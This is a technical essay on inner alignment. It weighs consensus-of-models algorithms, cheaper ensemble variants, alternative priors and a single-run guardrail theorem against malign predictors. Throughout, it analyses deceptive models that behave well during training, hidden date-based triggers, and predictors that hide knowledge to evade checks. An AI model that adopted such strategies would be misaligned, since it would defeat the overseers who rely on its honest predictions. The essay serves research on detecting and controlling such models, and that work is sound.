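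### The advantage of following one hypothesis

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski calls a 100-fold slowdown relative to ordinary deep learning the least of the consensus algorithm's problems.

Cohen replied that the slowdown disappears when the consensus algorithm is compared with an idealised learner that uses only its most probable hypothesis. That learner still has to evaluate all the others to find it, and the search takes most of the computation. The consensus algorithm does the same search but keeps the runners-up. It can also use the same shortcuts, such as updating the weights only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

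Suppose a learner compares a million programs on 1,000 past questions, which takes a billion evaluations. Answering 1,000 new questions then takes another 1,000 evaluations with the best program alone, or 100,000 with the best 100 programs. Even 100,000 adds only about 0.01 percent to the total, so Cohen's point clearly holds here. But if the learner answers a billion new questions without repeating the search, the total is two billion evaluations with the best program and 101 billion with the best 100, about 50 times as many. Widely used models are closer to this second case because they answer so many questions.

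Demski answered that deep learning saves most of the work by never comparing candidates. Gradient descent improves a single network step by step instead of evaluating a million candidates, so when it finishes there are no others to keep.

The nearest equivalents are earlier versions of the same network, saved during training, but Demski thought they would make a poor pool. They resemble one another, and the older ones are worse, so the developer would learn nothing from many of their disagreements. He also cited research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that happen to start with useful parameter values and are then strengthened by training. If the finished network contains an unfaithful part, an early form of it was probably there from the start. The developer therefore needs separate training runs, so both training and use take N times as much computation. Demski expected N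 to be large, because repeated runs of the same training process may produce the same fault.

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger also thought that developers would get more from a given amount of computation by using a local search like gradient descent than by tracking many hypotheses. Kosoy saw no sharp division between the two approaches. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian reasoning, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable amount of data, but conceded that it would take work to prove this for a given algorithm and to add a safety guarantee.

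Cohen thought his method reduced one problem to another, that of extracting a varied set of models from a neural network, perhaps with some changes to its training. He did not advocate training a language model from an astronomical number of starting points, and doubted that it would help much. If a large network already represents many hypotheses internally, extracting them might take little computation. Demski asked how anyone would check whether those hypotheses agree, and neither he nor Cohen had a method.

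On present evidence, Demski is right about the computation required for the systems people actually build. Cohen's argument shows that comparing candidates need not take much extra computation for a learner that already searches widely, but no leading developer is known to train its models that way.

### Listing every program

An exhaustive list of programs would avoid the fault that all training runs might share, but no computer can finish weighing the programs on it. The computer has to run them to see which reproduce the data. Some programs print nothing for a long time and then print the right answer, while others run forever without printing anything, and no computer can always tell which is which.

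No program can always tell whether another program will stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program that applies H to its own code, runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H would be wrong about this program, so H cannot exist. A computer that lists programs will therefore always have some left that might still fit.

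A time limit makes the list finite, but there are 2^(ℓ+1) − 1 strings of at most ℓ bits, so each extra bit doubles the work. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100s. An H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10²² operations a second. If each program may run for a million operations, all these chips together would need about two and a half minutes to run every program of up to 60 bits, and more than five million years to run every program of up to 100 bits. A hundred bits can hold about 12 characters of text, and a program that imitates a pharmacist would surely be much longer.

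### When ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰

Even if the developer somehow had the list, and queries had removed every program that was merely mistaken, about ε/δ candidates might remain, and the system would have to run them all. Christiano thought it quite possible that this ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and he believed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI theorist, agreed.

A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ means about 1.3 × 10³⁰ candidates. If each needs 10¹² operations to produce one token, together they need 1.3 × 10⁴² operations. Running at full speed, all the world's AI chips would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ seconds, or 2.7 trillion years, which is nearly 200 times the age of the universe. At the efficiency of an H100, which uses about 700 watts, producing one token from every candidate would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 40 minutes.

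Smaller ratios are easier to handle. If the shortest faithful program is g bits longer than the shortest effective unfaithful one, the ratio is about 2ᵍ.

| Extra bits in the faithful program | Candidates | Time per token with all the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.00007 seconds |
| 34 | 17 billion | About 1 second |
| 60 | 10¹⁸ | 2.4 years |
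| 100 | 10³⁰ | 2.7 trillion years |

The limit for running every candidate is therefore about 34 bits, even with every AI chip in the world. Ten times as many chips would add only about three bits.

These figures assume that the weight is spread over many candidates that behave differently. Christiano argued for such a large number on the grounds that anyone can add 100 bits to a short unfaithful program. If the added bits do nothing, all the copies give the same answers, so one copy could be run in place of the rest, and one query would remove them all. But Christiano noted that the extra bits could also be useful. For example, they might set the date on which the program gives its false answer, and 100 bits can encode 2¹⁰⁰ dates. The candidates then differ, and no general procedure can tell whether two arbitrary programs always give the same answers.

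The worst-case number of queries would also be about 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen judges the method by the long-run share of decisions that need a query, so he doesn't regard a large total as a failure by itself. If 0.1 percent of a hospital's 100,000 daily prescriptions needed a query, that would be 100 queries a day. The hospital might accept that, but it could not run 10³⁰ programs on even one prescription.

Kosoy did not expect a practical system to run every candidate. She pointed out that an unfaithful program is itself an efficient algorithm that somehow tracks two hypotheses, the world it predicts and its own place outside that world. A faithful algorithm should then be able to handle several hypotheses without listing them all. Christiano replied that nobody knew how to write such an algorithm. He added that the unfaithful program's task may be easier, because it can work with a short list of hypotheses,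 while the developer needs a range broad enough to include the true one.

### How large the ratio might be

The ratio depends on how much longer the shortest faithful program is than the shortest effective unfaithful one, if it is longer at all. Christiano would be surprised if the two lengths were within 100 bits of each other, which is one part in ten billion for a model of a trillion bits. The one exception he allowed is that a program's abilities might be separate from its aims. The two programs could then share nearly all of their trillion bits and differ only in a short part that specifies the aims.

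Cohen thought that removing the treacherous part of an unfaithful program would leave a shorter, faithful one. Christiano objected that a short program can generate a much longer one. For example, a short program that simulates a universe might produce beings who work out a long description of the pharmacist.

A faithful program might use the same shortcut by running the same universe and printing the beings' honest description of the pharmacist. Christiano thought the main question was whether this is always possible. The faithful program would have to specify where in the simulated universe the honest description is, which takes extra bits. An unfaithful program may not need to, because the beings put their chosen predictions where the program reads its output. Nobody in the discussion estimated the difference in length.

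Christiano pointed out that if Cohen is right, the developer doesn't need a pool and can use the simplest program that fits the data. Cohen agreed. That was his main view, and he worked on the consensus method in case it was wrong. The method is therefore most useful if the faithful program is slightly longer than the unfaithful one. If the developer had to run every candidate, the difference could be at most about 34 bits in a trillion.

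If his main view was wrong, Cohen's next guess was that the faithful program is only slightly longer. He pictured the difference as random noise of some number of bits, whereas Christiano thought in percentages. If the difference is equally likely to favour either program and has a standard deviation of 20 bits, there is only about a 4 percent chance that the faithful program is more than 34 bits longer. If the standard deviation is 0.01 percent of a trillion bits, or 100 million bits, the chance is almost 50 percent. Neither gave evidence for a particular distribution.

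Kosoy first argued that the ratio ε/δ could not be a serious problem. It should be small unless the laws of our universe are much simpler to describe as part of a hostile simulation, and in that case we very probably live in such a simulation and have worse things to worry about than AI. Christiano answered that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer will probably reason about which parts of reality matter for its predictions, but that this doesn't mean reality works that way.

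Kosoy later marked her argument as wrong. Her correction concerned bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in a universe the predictor's data come from. Simulators who care only about important decisions would consider fewer locations, a point that partly changed Cole Wyeth's mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Specifying one of 10³⁰ possible locations takes about 100 bits, but if the simulators would consider only 1,000 of them, it takes about 10. The simulation hypothesis then saves about 90 bits without explaining anything more about the laws of physics.

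As a remedy, Kosoy proposed a prior that favours short programs for a hypothesis's physics but draws its bridge rules from randomly built machines with a fixed, usually very large, number of internal states. Every hypothesis then has plenty of room for its bridge rules, so shortening them brings little advantage.

Christiano had considered something similar and found a way around it. A hypothesis could use a simple universe that runs every possible computation, then let the bridge rules pick out a particular one. Kosoy replied that this would be very unlikely under her prior. To pick out a program of n bits, the random machine would have to contain a specific pattern of about n states. In a machine with m states, the probability of that is roughly m⁻ⁿ. For n = 100 and m = 1,000,000, it is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ for writing the program directly.

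Christiano still worried that an adversary could exploit any mistake in choosing the prior. Besides bridge rules, the developer has to choose a programming language and decide how a predictor should account for its own existence as an observer. Kosoy thought most mistakes would be harmless. Beings from a universe that the prior wrongly favours would tend to share the prior's bias and look for universes that fit that bias, so they would be poor at imitating ours. Christiano preferred to make the predictor as good at reasoning as any being inside its hypotheses, so that it would notice whatever they noticed.

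Kosoy has also worked on removing bridge rules altogether. In late 2021 she and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she explains in an interview, AXRP's *14* (2022). She claims it removes the unfaithful hypotheses' enormous advantage in length, though it doesn't eliminate those hypotheses. She suspects that a system using it would come to share its user's beliefs, but she has no proof.

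In another reply, Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* defends the original prior by arguing that an honest hypothesis can save the same bits. Suppose the simulators choose at random among worlds where an important decision can be exploited. The honest hypothesis is that the data are a random sample from those worlds. It shortens the description of the location just as much, without describing any simulators. If the version with simulators were still simpler, they add, we should believe it about our own world too.

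This is a strong reply if someone can define "important and exploitable" in few bits. The simulators' hypothesis doesn't have to include that definition, because the simulators could work it out themselves. Mark Xu guessed that describing a universe that produces such beings would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, but nobody has written a definition of an exploitable decision to compare with that. The disagreement is again about whether a program that leads to a definition can be shorter than the definition itself.

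None of these arguments measures ε/δ for networks trained by gradient descent, which doesn't pick programs by their length in bits. For a pool of 100 trained models, the important quantities are how often training produces an unfaithful model and how often it produces a faithful one, and we can infer little about either from the argument about 2¹⁰⁰. That argument is a much better reason to doubt that listing every program will ever be practical.

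### What a developer saves by running one model

A developer who trains and runs one model instead of 100, each costing as much as Grok 4, saves about $48.5 billion in training and 99 percent of the cost of each answer. The developer also never has to wait for the slowest candidate or for a person to settle a disagreement. The savings can go toward a larger model, or the developer can charge a hundredth of the price for the same answer.

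Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer can do. If running one model costs the hospital a cent per prescription, running 100 costs a dollar. A wrong "safe" costs $1,000,000, so the extra 99 cents is worth paying if the pool prevents such an error more than about once in a million prescriptions. If the worst error costs $10, as it might when a model drafts a routine letter, the pool would have to prevent an error in about one of every ten letters.

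The hospital suffers the consequences of its own mistakes, so it has a reason to pay for the pool. A developer whose errors mostly harm other people has less reason to. If its customers can't tell whether an answer came from one model or from 100 that agreed, they will probably buy the single model, because it is cheaper and gives the same answer to almost every question.

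## Cheaper versions and the guarantees they give up

A developer who can't afford the full pool can save money by training fewer candidates, having them share most of their parameters, or relying on other evidence that an answer is safe. Most of these options weaken or remove the full method's main protection, which is that a faithful candidate can block any harmful answer.

### A hundred training runs

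Demski's version for neural networks trains about 100 of them and runs them all. Nobody can tell whether these are the 100 most probable candidates, so he suggests restating the guarantee in terms of how often training produces an unfaithful model. If each training run independently produces an unfaithful model with probability m, all N models are unfaithful with probability mᴺ. With 100 models, this probability is about one in a million even if m is 0.87. With five models, m would have to be below about 0.06 to make the probability that small.

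Demski points out that the faithful candidate must also be at least as capable as the unfaithful ones, because otherwise a few unlucky questions could eliminate it. Suppose 13 percent of runs are faithful, but only a tenth of those are capable enough. The probability that 100 runs contain no suitable candidate is then 27 percent instead of one in a million. The developer can't measure m by ordinary testing, since unfaithful models pass the tests. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which they aren't if they share data and methods.

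A small pool is also useful only if its members disagree. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures this disagreement, or spread, by how much pooling the models' predictions reduces their average loss. Suppose the true answer is "safe", and two models give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average log loss is 0.58 bits. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling gives "safe" a probability of 0.75, for a loss of 0.42 bits. The spread is the difference, 0.16 bits. If both models had given "safe" the same probability, the spread would be zero, however wrong they were.

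In 72 comparisons of public language models, the spread shrank as the models grew. The fitted curves imply that it falls by 24 to 37 percent with each tenfold increase in model size. Hubinger was right to expect less variation between larger networks, but the decline is slow. The models' shared error fell faster in every family, so disagreement revealed a growing fraction of the total avoidable error. The size of that fraction depends on how much error no model could avoid, which is uncertain. The spread could be several times higher on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, where a consensus rule most depends on disagreement.

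These are averages over ordinary predictions, so they are weak evidence about a rare harmful answer. A small ensemble may also be less accurate. With the same total compute, most groups of two or three models predicted worse than one larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size.

### Sharing most of the parameters

A developer can save compute by training one network partway, copying it, and training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with small models that predict text one byte at a time. If the copies share a fraction f of their training, they lose about 0.857 × f^0.445 of the spread that independent runs would have. Training N copies takes as much compute as f + N(1 − f) full runs.

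| Shared part of training | Cost of 100 candidates, in full runs | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None |
| 12.5% | 87.6 | 34% |
| 50% | 50.5 | 63% |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 10.9 | 82% |

Sharing an eighth of the training thus saves an eighth of the cost but loses a third of the disagreement.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) require even fewer resources. The developer freezes a trained network and adds a small correction to some of its weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five such adapters with different seeds, generates an answer with each, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. For reward models, *RewardUQ* (2026) describes both an ensemble of adapters and a simpler one in which only the output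 heads differ.

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) measures disagreement between adapters at each token. It takes the entropy of their average prediction and subtracts the average of their separate entropies. If one adapter gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the result is 0.53 bits. If both give it 0.5, the result is 0 because their predictions are the same, even though both are uncertain. The method averages this difference over only the most uncertain tokens, since the adapters trivially agree on tokens such as code indentation.

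Adapters save more memory than computation, because each one changes the network's intermediate values and so needs its own calculation. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that training several independent models took about three times the peak memory of training one adapter. The paper's method instead learns a probability distribution over adapters, which takes 1.003 times the memory and 1.229 times the training time. Estimating uncertainty still requires drawing several adapters from the distribution and running each one.

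Adapters take less compute to train, but they disagree very little. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on a network that had completed 62.5 percent of its training. The adapters' spread was two to four times smaller than that of full copies made at the same point. By the formula above, full copies keep about 30 percent of the independent spread, so the adapters keep roughly 8 to 15 percent. In another of their experiments, rewarding models for disagreeing raised the spread but made each model worse, which largely cancelled the gain.

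An epistemic neural network is a single network with an extra random input. Changing that input changes the network's answers, so one network can represent many candidates. Researchers test such networks on several questions at once, an approach that *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) explains for a different kind of model. Suppose one coin is fair and another always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. Each coin has a 1/2 probability of heads on a single toss, but two tosses match with probability 1/2 for the first coin and 1 for the second. A single observation would settle every later prediction only for the second coin.

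*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an epistemic neural network to choose which language-model responses people should rate. It claims a potential 1,000-fold reduction in data compared with training on feedback collected in advance, though part of that gain comes from updating the model as feedback arrives. The result suggests that measures of disagreement that take little compute can find informative queries, but it doesn't show that an answer is right when measured disagreement is zero. If the shared network has learned a hidden trigger, the trigger may affect the predictions from every head, adapter and random input, in which case their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond a single candidate's prediction.

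### Exact agreement in simple models

For some simple models, a computer can check, without listing the consistent candidates, whether they all agree. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) does this for a program that translates questions into database commands. The paper assumes that each word contributes a fixed set of symbols, possibly none, to the command. The training examples pair whole questions with whole commands but don't show which word contributes which symbol.

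Suppose there are three examples:

- "area of Iowa" becomes AREA, IOWA.
- "cities in Iowa" becomes CITY, IOWA.
- "cities in Ohio" becomes CITY, OHIO.

Four dictionaries fit, because either "area" or "of" can contribute AREA, and either "cities" or "in" can contribute CITY. All four translate "area of Ohio" as AREA, OHIO, so the system can safely answer. They give different translations of "cities of Ohio", so the system abstains.

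A real vocabulary allows too many dictionaries to list. Khani and colleagues used 172 words and 57 symbols in their main experiment, which allows 2^9,804 dictionaries even if each word contributes each symbol at most once. They avoid listing the dictionaries by also allowing fractional contributions, so that those that fit the examples form a continuous region. The system picks one dictionary inside the region and a second at random from a small ball around it. If the two give the same answer to a question, then with probability 1 every dictionary in the region gives that answer.

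For example, "area" might contribute 0.5 of AREA in the first dictionary and 0.37 in the second, with "of" contributing the rest. Both dictionaries give "area of Ohio" exactly one AREA, but they disagree on "cities of Ohio", giving it 0.5 and 0.63 of an AREA, so the system abstains. They would agree only if the random choice were exactly 0.5, which has probability 0. Allowing fractions enlarges the set of candidates, so it can cause unnecessary abstentions but never a wrong answer.

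If the system also allows negative contributions, it can answer exactly the questions formed by adding and subtracting training questions. For example, "area of Ohio" is "area of Iowa" plus "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa". Labelling such a combination is useless because the system can already answer it. Skipping these questions halved the number of labelled examples needed for the same performance.

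The guarantee covers any question, even one an adversary picks, as long as the true dictionary has the assumed form and the examples are correct. If an adversary may have changed up to a known number of symbols in the examples, a slower version keeps every dictionary that fits them with at most that many errors. Its answers are still always correct, but it abstains more often.

On GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about American geography, the system trained on 600 questions in under 30 seconds. It recovered the right symbols for 70 percent of the 280 test questions and the full command for 59 percent, and gave no wrong answers. The best ordinary system at the time had 91.1 percent precision and recall. With zero errors in about 165 full commands, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The proof doesn't rule out such errors here, because real words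 don't exactly fit the form it assumes.

This method keeps the full consensus guarantee with two evaluations per question, but only for very simple models. A sum of separate contributions can't express that two drugs may each be safe and still be dangerous together. The hospital could add a term for each pair of drugs, but 2,000 drugs make 1,999,000 pairs, and the system would have to abstain on nearly every pair it had never seen. Demski thinks checking agreement without computing the separate candidates would be rather difficult for deep learning.

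### Training a challenger for each question

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy describes a challenger, a second model that must give the opposite answer to the original. If the challenger is almost as easy to train as the original, the system queries.

One successful search could replace a huge pool of candidates. Even if 2¹⁰⁰ candidates fit the data, the system only has to find one plausible candidate that disagrees with its best model. But it needs a threshold for plausibility. Suppose it could measure a model's length in bits, and the faithful predictor might be up to g bits longer than the best model. The system would then have to query whenever it found a disagreeing candidate within g bits of the best model.

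A copy of the original model with one exception added is always a possible challenger. Singling out one of 100,000 prescriptions takes about 17 bits, plus a little code, so if g is much more than 17, the system will query on every prescription. Christiano would be surprised if the shortest faithful and unfaithful programs were within 100 bits of each other. If the unfaithful one is shorter, g would have to be at least as large as the difference.

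Training a challenger is also expensive. If fine-tuning takes 1,000 steps with 32 examples each, and each example costs three times as much as an answer, one challenger costs as much as 96,000 answers, or $960 at a cent per answer. A call to the pharmacist costs $20, so the method makes sense only where the true answer is much more expensive or unavailable. Even if the search finds no plausible challenger, one may still exist. Kosoy offered the idea as one of several and reported no experiment.

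### Training one model to abstain

Kosoy's other single-model proposal is the predictor trained on artificial worlds with a reward for caution. When that reward's parameter a is 0.1, a prediction scores better than abstaining only if it overstates no outcome's probability by more than about 11 percent. The trained model takes no more compute to run than any other model of its size. The extra work is in generating the worlds and training on them.

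Hubinger objected that nothing ensures that the trained model pursues this reward, and that there is no faithful candidate to check it. Kosoy replied that the developer can compare the model's score in the artificial worlds with the best possible score, which is known, and with the score for always abstaining. Kosoy argued that a model that pursued something else would score below the best possible score. Hubinger answered that a deceptive model would choose to score well during training.

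To support this, he compared two models that both search for actions that serve a goal. The first has the goal its developers intended, so it must contain a full description of that goal. The second is deceptive and can have almost any goal, because nearly every goal gives it a reason to behave well until training ends. A search that favours simple models may therefore find the deceptive one first. Kosoy replied that her reward is simple to describe, and that a model can't wait for training to end if it can't distinguish training from deployment.

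They also disagreed about whether such a predictor would be competitive. Kosoy argued that an unfaithful model must already contain the information that its answer is false, which is the information it needs to abstain. A training process strong enough to produce that model should therefore also be able to produce one that uses this information to abstain. Hubinger thought the abstaining model would probably be more complicated and harder for gradient descent to find. He also expected later training on real data to outweigh whatever the model had learned from artificial worlds.

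A perfect score rules out a model that is merely careless, but it rules out a deceptive one only if the real world is like a random draw from the artificial ones, an assumption Hubinger doubted.

### Changing the prior

The pool could be much smaller if unfaithful programs started with less weight. A speed prior is meant to do this by penalizing running time. In a simple version, a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps gets weight proportional to 2^−ℓ/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit.

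That penalty grows slowly with running time. A program that simulates a universe for 10¹⁰⁰ steps loses 332 bits, while a direct model of the pharmacist that runs for 10¹⁵ steps loses 50. If the universe takes 8,000 bits to describe and the direct model takes a trillion, the simulated universe still has far more weight. A fixed limit on running time would exclude the simulation. But neither measure does much to reduce the weight of an ordinary program with a treacherous insertion, since checking for a trigger can take very little time.

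Kosoy's mixture of simplicity and ease of computation is the prior that leaves ample room for bridge rules, which specify where the predictor's data come from. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, she builds it in four steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis about the world from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Draw a number n, with probability proportional to 1/n^(1+c) for some small c.
3. Build a machine with n internal states and random rules for moving between them.
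4. Run the hypothesis's output through the machine to get the predictor's data.

With c at 0.1, about half of the machines have more than 1,000 states and a quarter have more than a million. Kosoy gave no proof but hoped to show that two reasoners in the same universe, with this prior and roughly the same information, would reach similar beliefs.

Kosoy also answered Christiano's worry about exploitable mistakes in the prior by arguing that a good enough match is sufficient, since any two reasonable programming languages lead to similar Solomonoff priors. But those priors are similar only up to a constant factor, which can be enormous. Switching between two languages whose program lengths differ by 100 bits can change ε/δ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Kosoy noted that her prior differs from the original only by a constant factor, and that the original problem was also "merely" a constant factor.

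If a new prior made ε much smaller than δ, the developer could save compute by running only the most probable candidate instead of a pool, but then nothing would detect a wrong choice of prior. A smaller improvement would still help, since each bit of improvement halves the number of unfaithful candidates to run. Going from 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to the 2³⁴ that all the world's AI chips could run would take 66 bits. It's unclear how to apply either prior to gradient descent, which doesn't draw programs from an explicit prior.

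### Relying on a single training run

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that one training run may be enough. The paper's predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Before training, another process rewrites most sentences in the data as reports, so "this drug is safe" might become "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe". Only direct measurements, proofs and similar records appear as facts. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior given this fixed dataset.

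The developer must not reward or select a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This rules out the usual training on human approval. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as the developer scores only the accuracy of those forecasts.

A guardrail then uses the same predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it abstains. If answering raises the log-odds of harm too much, the system abstains. Each answer therefore takes about three evaluations instead of one. The cautious Bayesian oracle uses the most pessimistic of several theories, but this guardrail depends on a single predictor, which could understate the harm every time. The main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

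Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm above a chosen limit, compared with always abstaining. They sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 is

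P(the predictor is dangerous after t training steps) ≤ C × R

The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous share of each band by at most C, so that share is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million at every step of training. This probability is the rate of bad runs, which Demski's version does not measure. If it were that low, a pool would add little.

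The theorem assumes that C is finite and that training can't produce a predictor that had no chance of arising at the start. With finitely many bands, some finite C always satisfies the inequality, but the bound is useless if the product is 1 or more. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that R and C are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1 percent, all 10,000 would occur with probability 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the number only illustrates the scale.

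Treating the errors as independent is misleading here, because one network produces all 10,000 estimates. A single rule, such as "report low risk after a certain date", could cause every error. Under a simplicity prior, a 20-bit rule would reduce a program's weight only about a millionfold, not by the factor of 10^20,000 that independence would imply.

Appendix B of the paper replaces the independence estimate with a geometric one. It bounds the dangerous share of a band by

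exp(K + I + ln H − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways predictors in the band can err, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rare as d grows. The other terms weaken the bound. K measures how strongly features visible to training, such as the size of gradients, can single out dangerous predictors. I measures how far the random starting point favours them, and H is the number of harmful patterns.

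In the simplest case, errors are equally likely in every direction. Suppose d is 1,000, ten of those dimensions matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if those ten contain at least a tenth of its total squared error, compared with a hundredth on average. The formula for this case gives dΨ = 72, so the dangerous share is at most about 4 × 10⁻³² before the other terms are included. This limit rises to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ if those terms add up to 30, and exceeds 1 if they add up to 80.

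According to the appendix, the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which the network can change a lot with little effect on its loss. A hidden trigger that no training question activates would be such an error. The paper requires training to include questions about harm, which should expose some of these triggers, but the questions can't cover every condition that might activate one.

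The argument that C is small assumes that training does not favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues formalise this assumption as a symmetry requirement. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping their labels must not affect training. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published prediction influences its next step. A predictor with mirror symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from everywhere, because it would have to pull equally hard toward −5 on the other side. It could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. This limited protection applies only to predictors that have the symmetry, and the paper requires symmetry of the training process, not of each predictor.

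One objection the paper answers is that a system trained for accuracy might try to make the world easier to predict. In the paper's design, the current run never receives information about what its predictions caused. The developer may add later observations to the data for a future run, but may not choose between predictors based on their effects. Another objection is that publishing a prediction can make it true or false. The system therefore treats publication as an action, forecasts its effect, and looks for an answer that would remain accurate after publication. If there are several, an explicit and audited rule chooses among them.

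The objection from *Eliciting latent knowledge* is harder to answer. A second component proposes explanations in ordinary language, and the predictor estimates whether each statement in them is true. This makes some of the predictor's reasoning visible, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may contain knowledge that never appears in words. They then rely on the claim that a predictor hiding such knowledge for a harmful purpose would be rare.

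That claim raises the disagreement about ε/δ again. A random network almost never predicts well, so nobody can simply sample the low-loss bands to measure R. Among predictors that predict well, R depends on how common unfaithful ones are, which Christiano and Cohen could not settle. Forbidding rewards for consequences removes one reason for training to favour a deceptive predictor, but it doesn't show that deceptive predictors are rare among those with low loss.

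Even if R and C are small, the guarantee also has limits. It measures harm by the ideal posterior, which may be wrong about the world, and it assumes abstaining is the safe choice. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors. The paper's appendix has a simpler result that doesn't need C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and the system is then as safe as that posterior would be with the guardrail. This result doesn't apply to a predictor whose training stops earlier.

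The paper reports no experiment and leaves validation to future work. It proposes trying to refute the argument by training many networks from different random starting points and searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small.

| Version | Procedure | Cost relative to one model | Evidence | Guarantee given up |
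|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 training runs | Train separately and query when they disagree | 100 times for training and use | Spread falls 24 to 37% with each tenfold increase in size | A faithful candidate is only probable, at a rate nobody has measured |
| Late branching | Copy a partly trained network and finish each copy separately | 50.5 times for training 100 copies that share half of it, 100 times for use | Loses 63% of the spread | The same, and the copies share any early fault |
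| Adapters or heads | Add several small trainable parts to one network | Little extra memory, but about one evaluation per adapter | Adapters keep roughly 8 to 15% of the spread | No protection from faults in the shared network |
| Epistemic neural network | Vary a random input to one network | One network, run with several inputs | Claimed potential 1,000-fold saving in feedback data | No protection from faults in the shared network |
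| Exact agreement | Compare two suitably chosen solutions | Two evaluations | No errors, with full answers to 59% of test questions | None within the model class, but the class is too simple for most tasks |
| Challenger | Train a model to give the opposite answer | A training run for every question, perhaps 96,000 answers' worth | No experiment | The search may miss a plausible candidate that disagrees |
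| Model trained to abstain | Reward caution in artificial worlds | One model to run, plus the artificial training | No experiment | No faithful candidate can block an answer |
| Changed prior | Give less weight to slow programs or to short descriptions of location | One model, if the prior works | No proof or experiment for Kosoy's mixture | Nothing detects a wrong choice of prior |
| Single training run | Train on fixed data without rewarding consequences, and add a guardrail | One training run and about three evaluations per answer | A theorem, but no measurement of R or C | Safety depends on dangerous predictors being rare |
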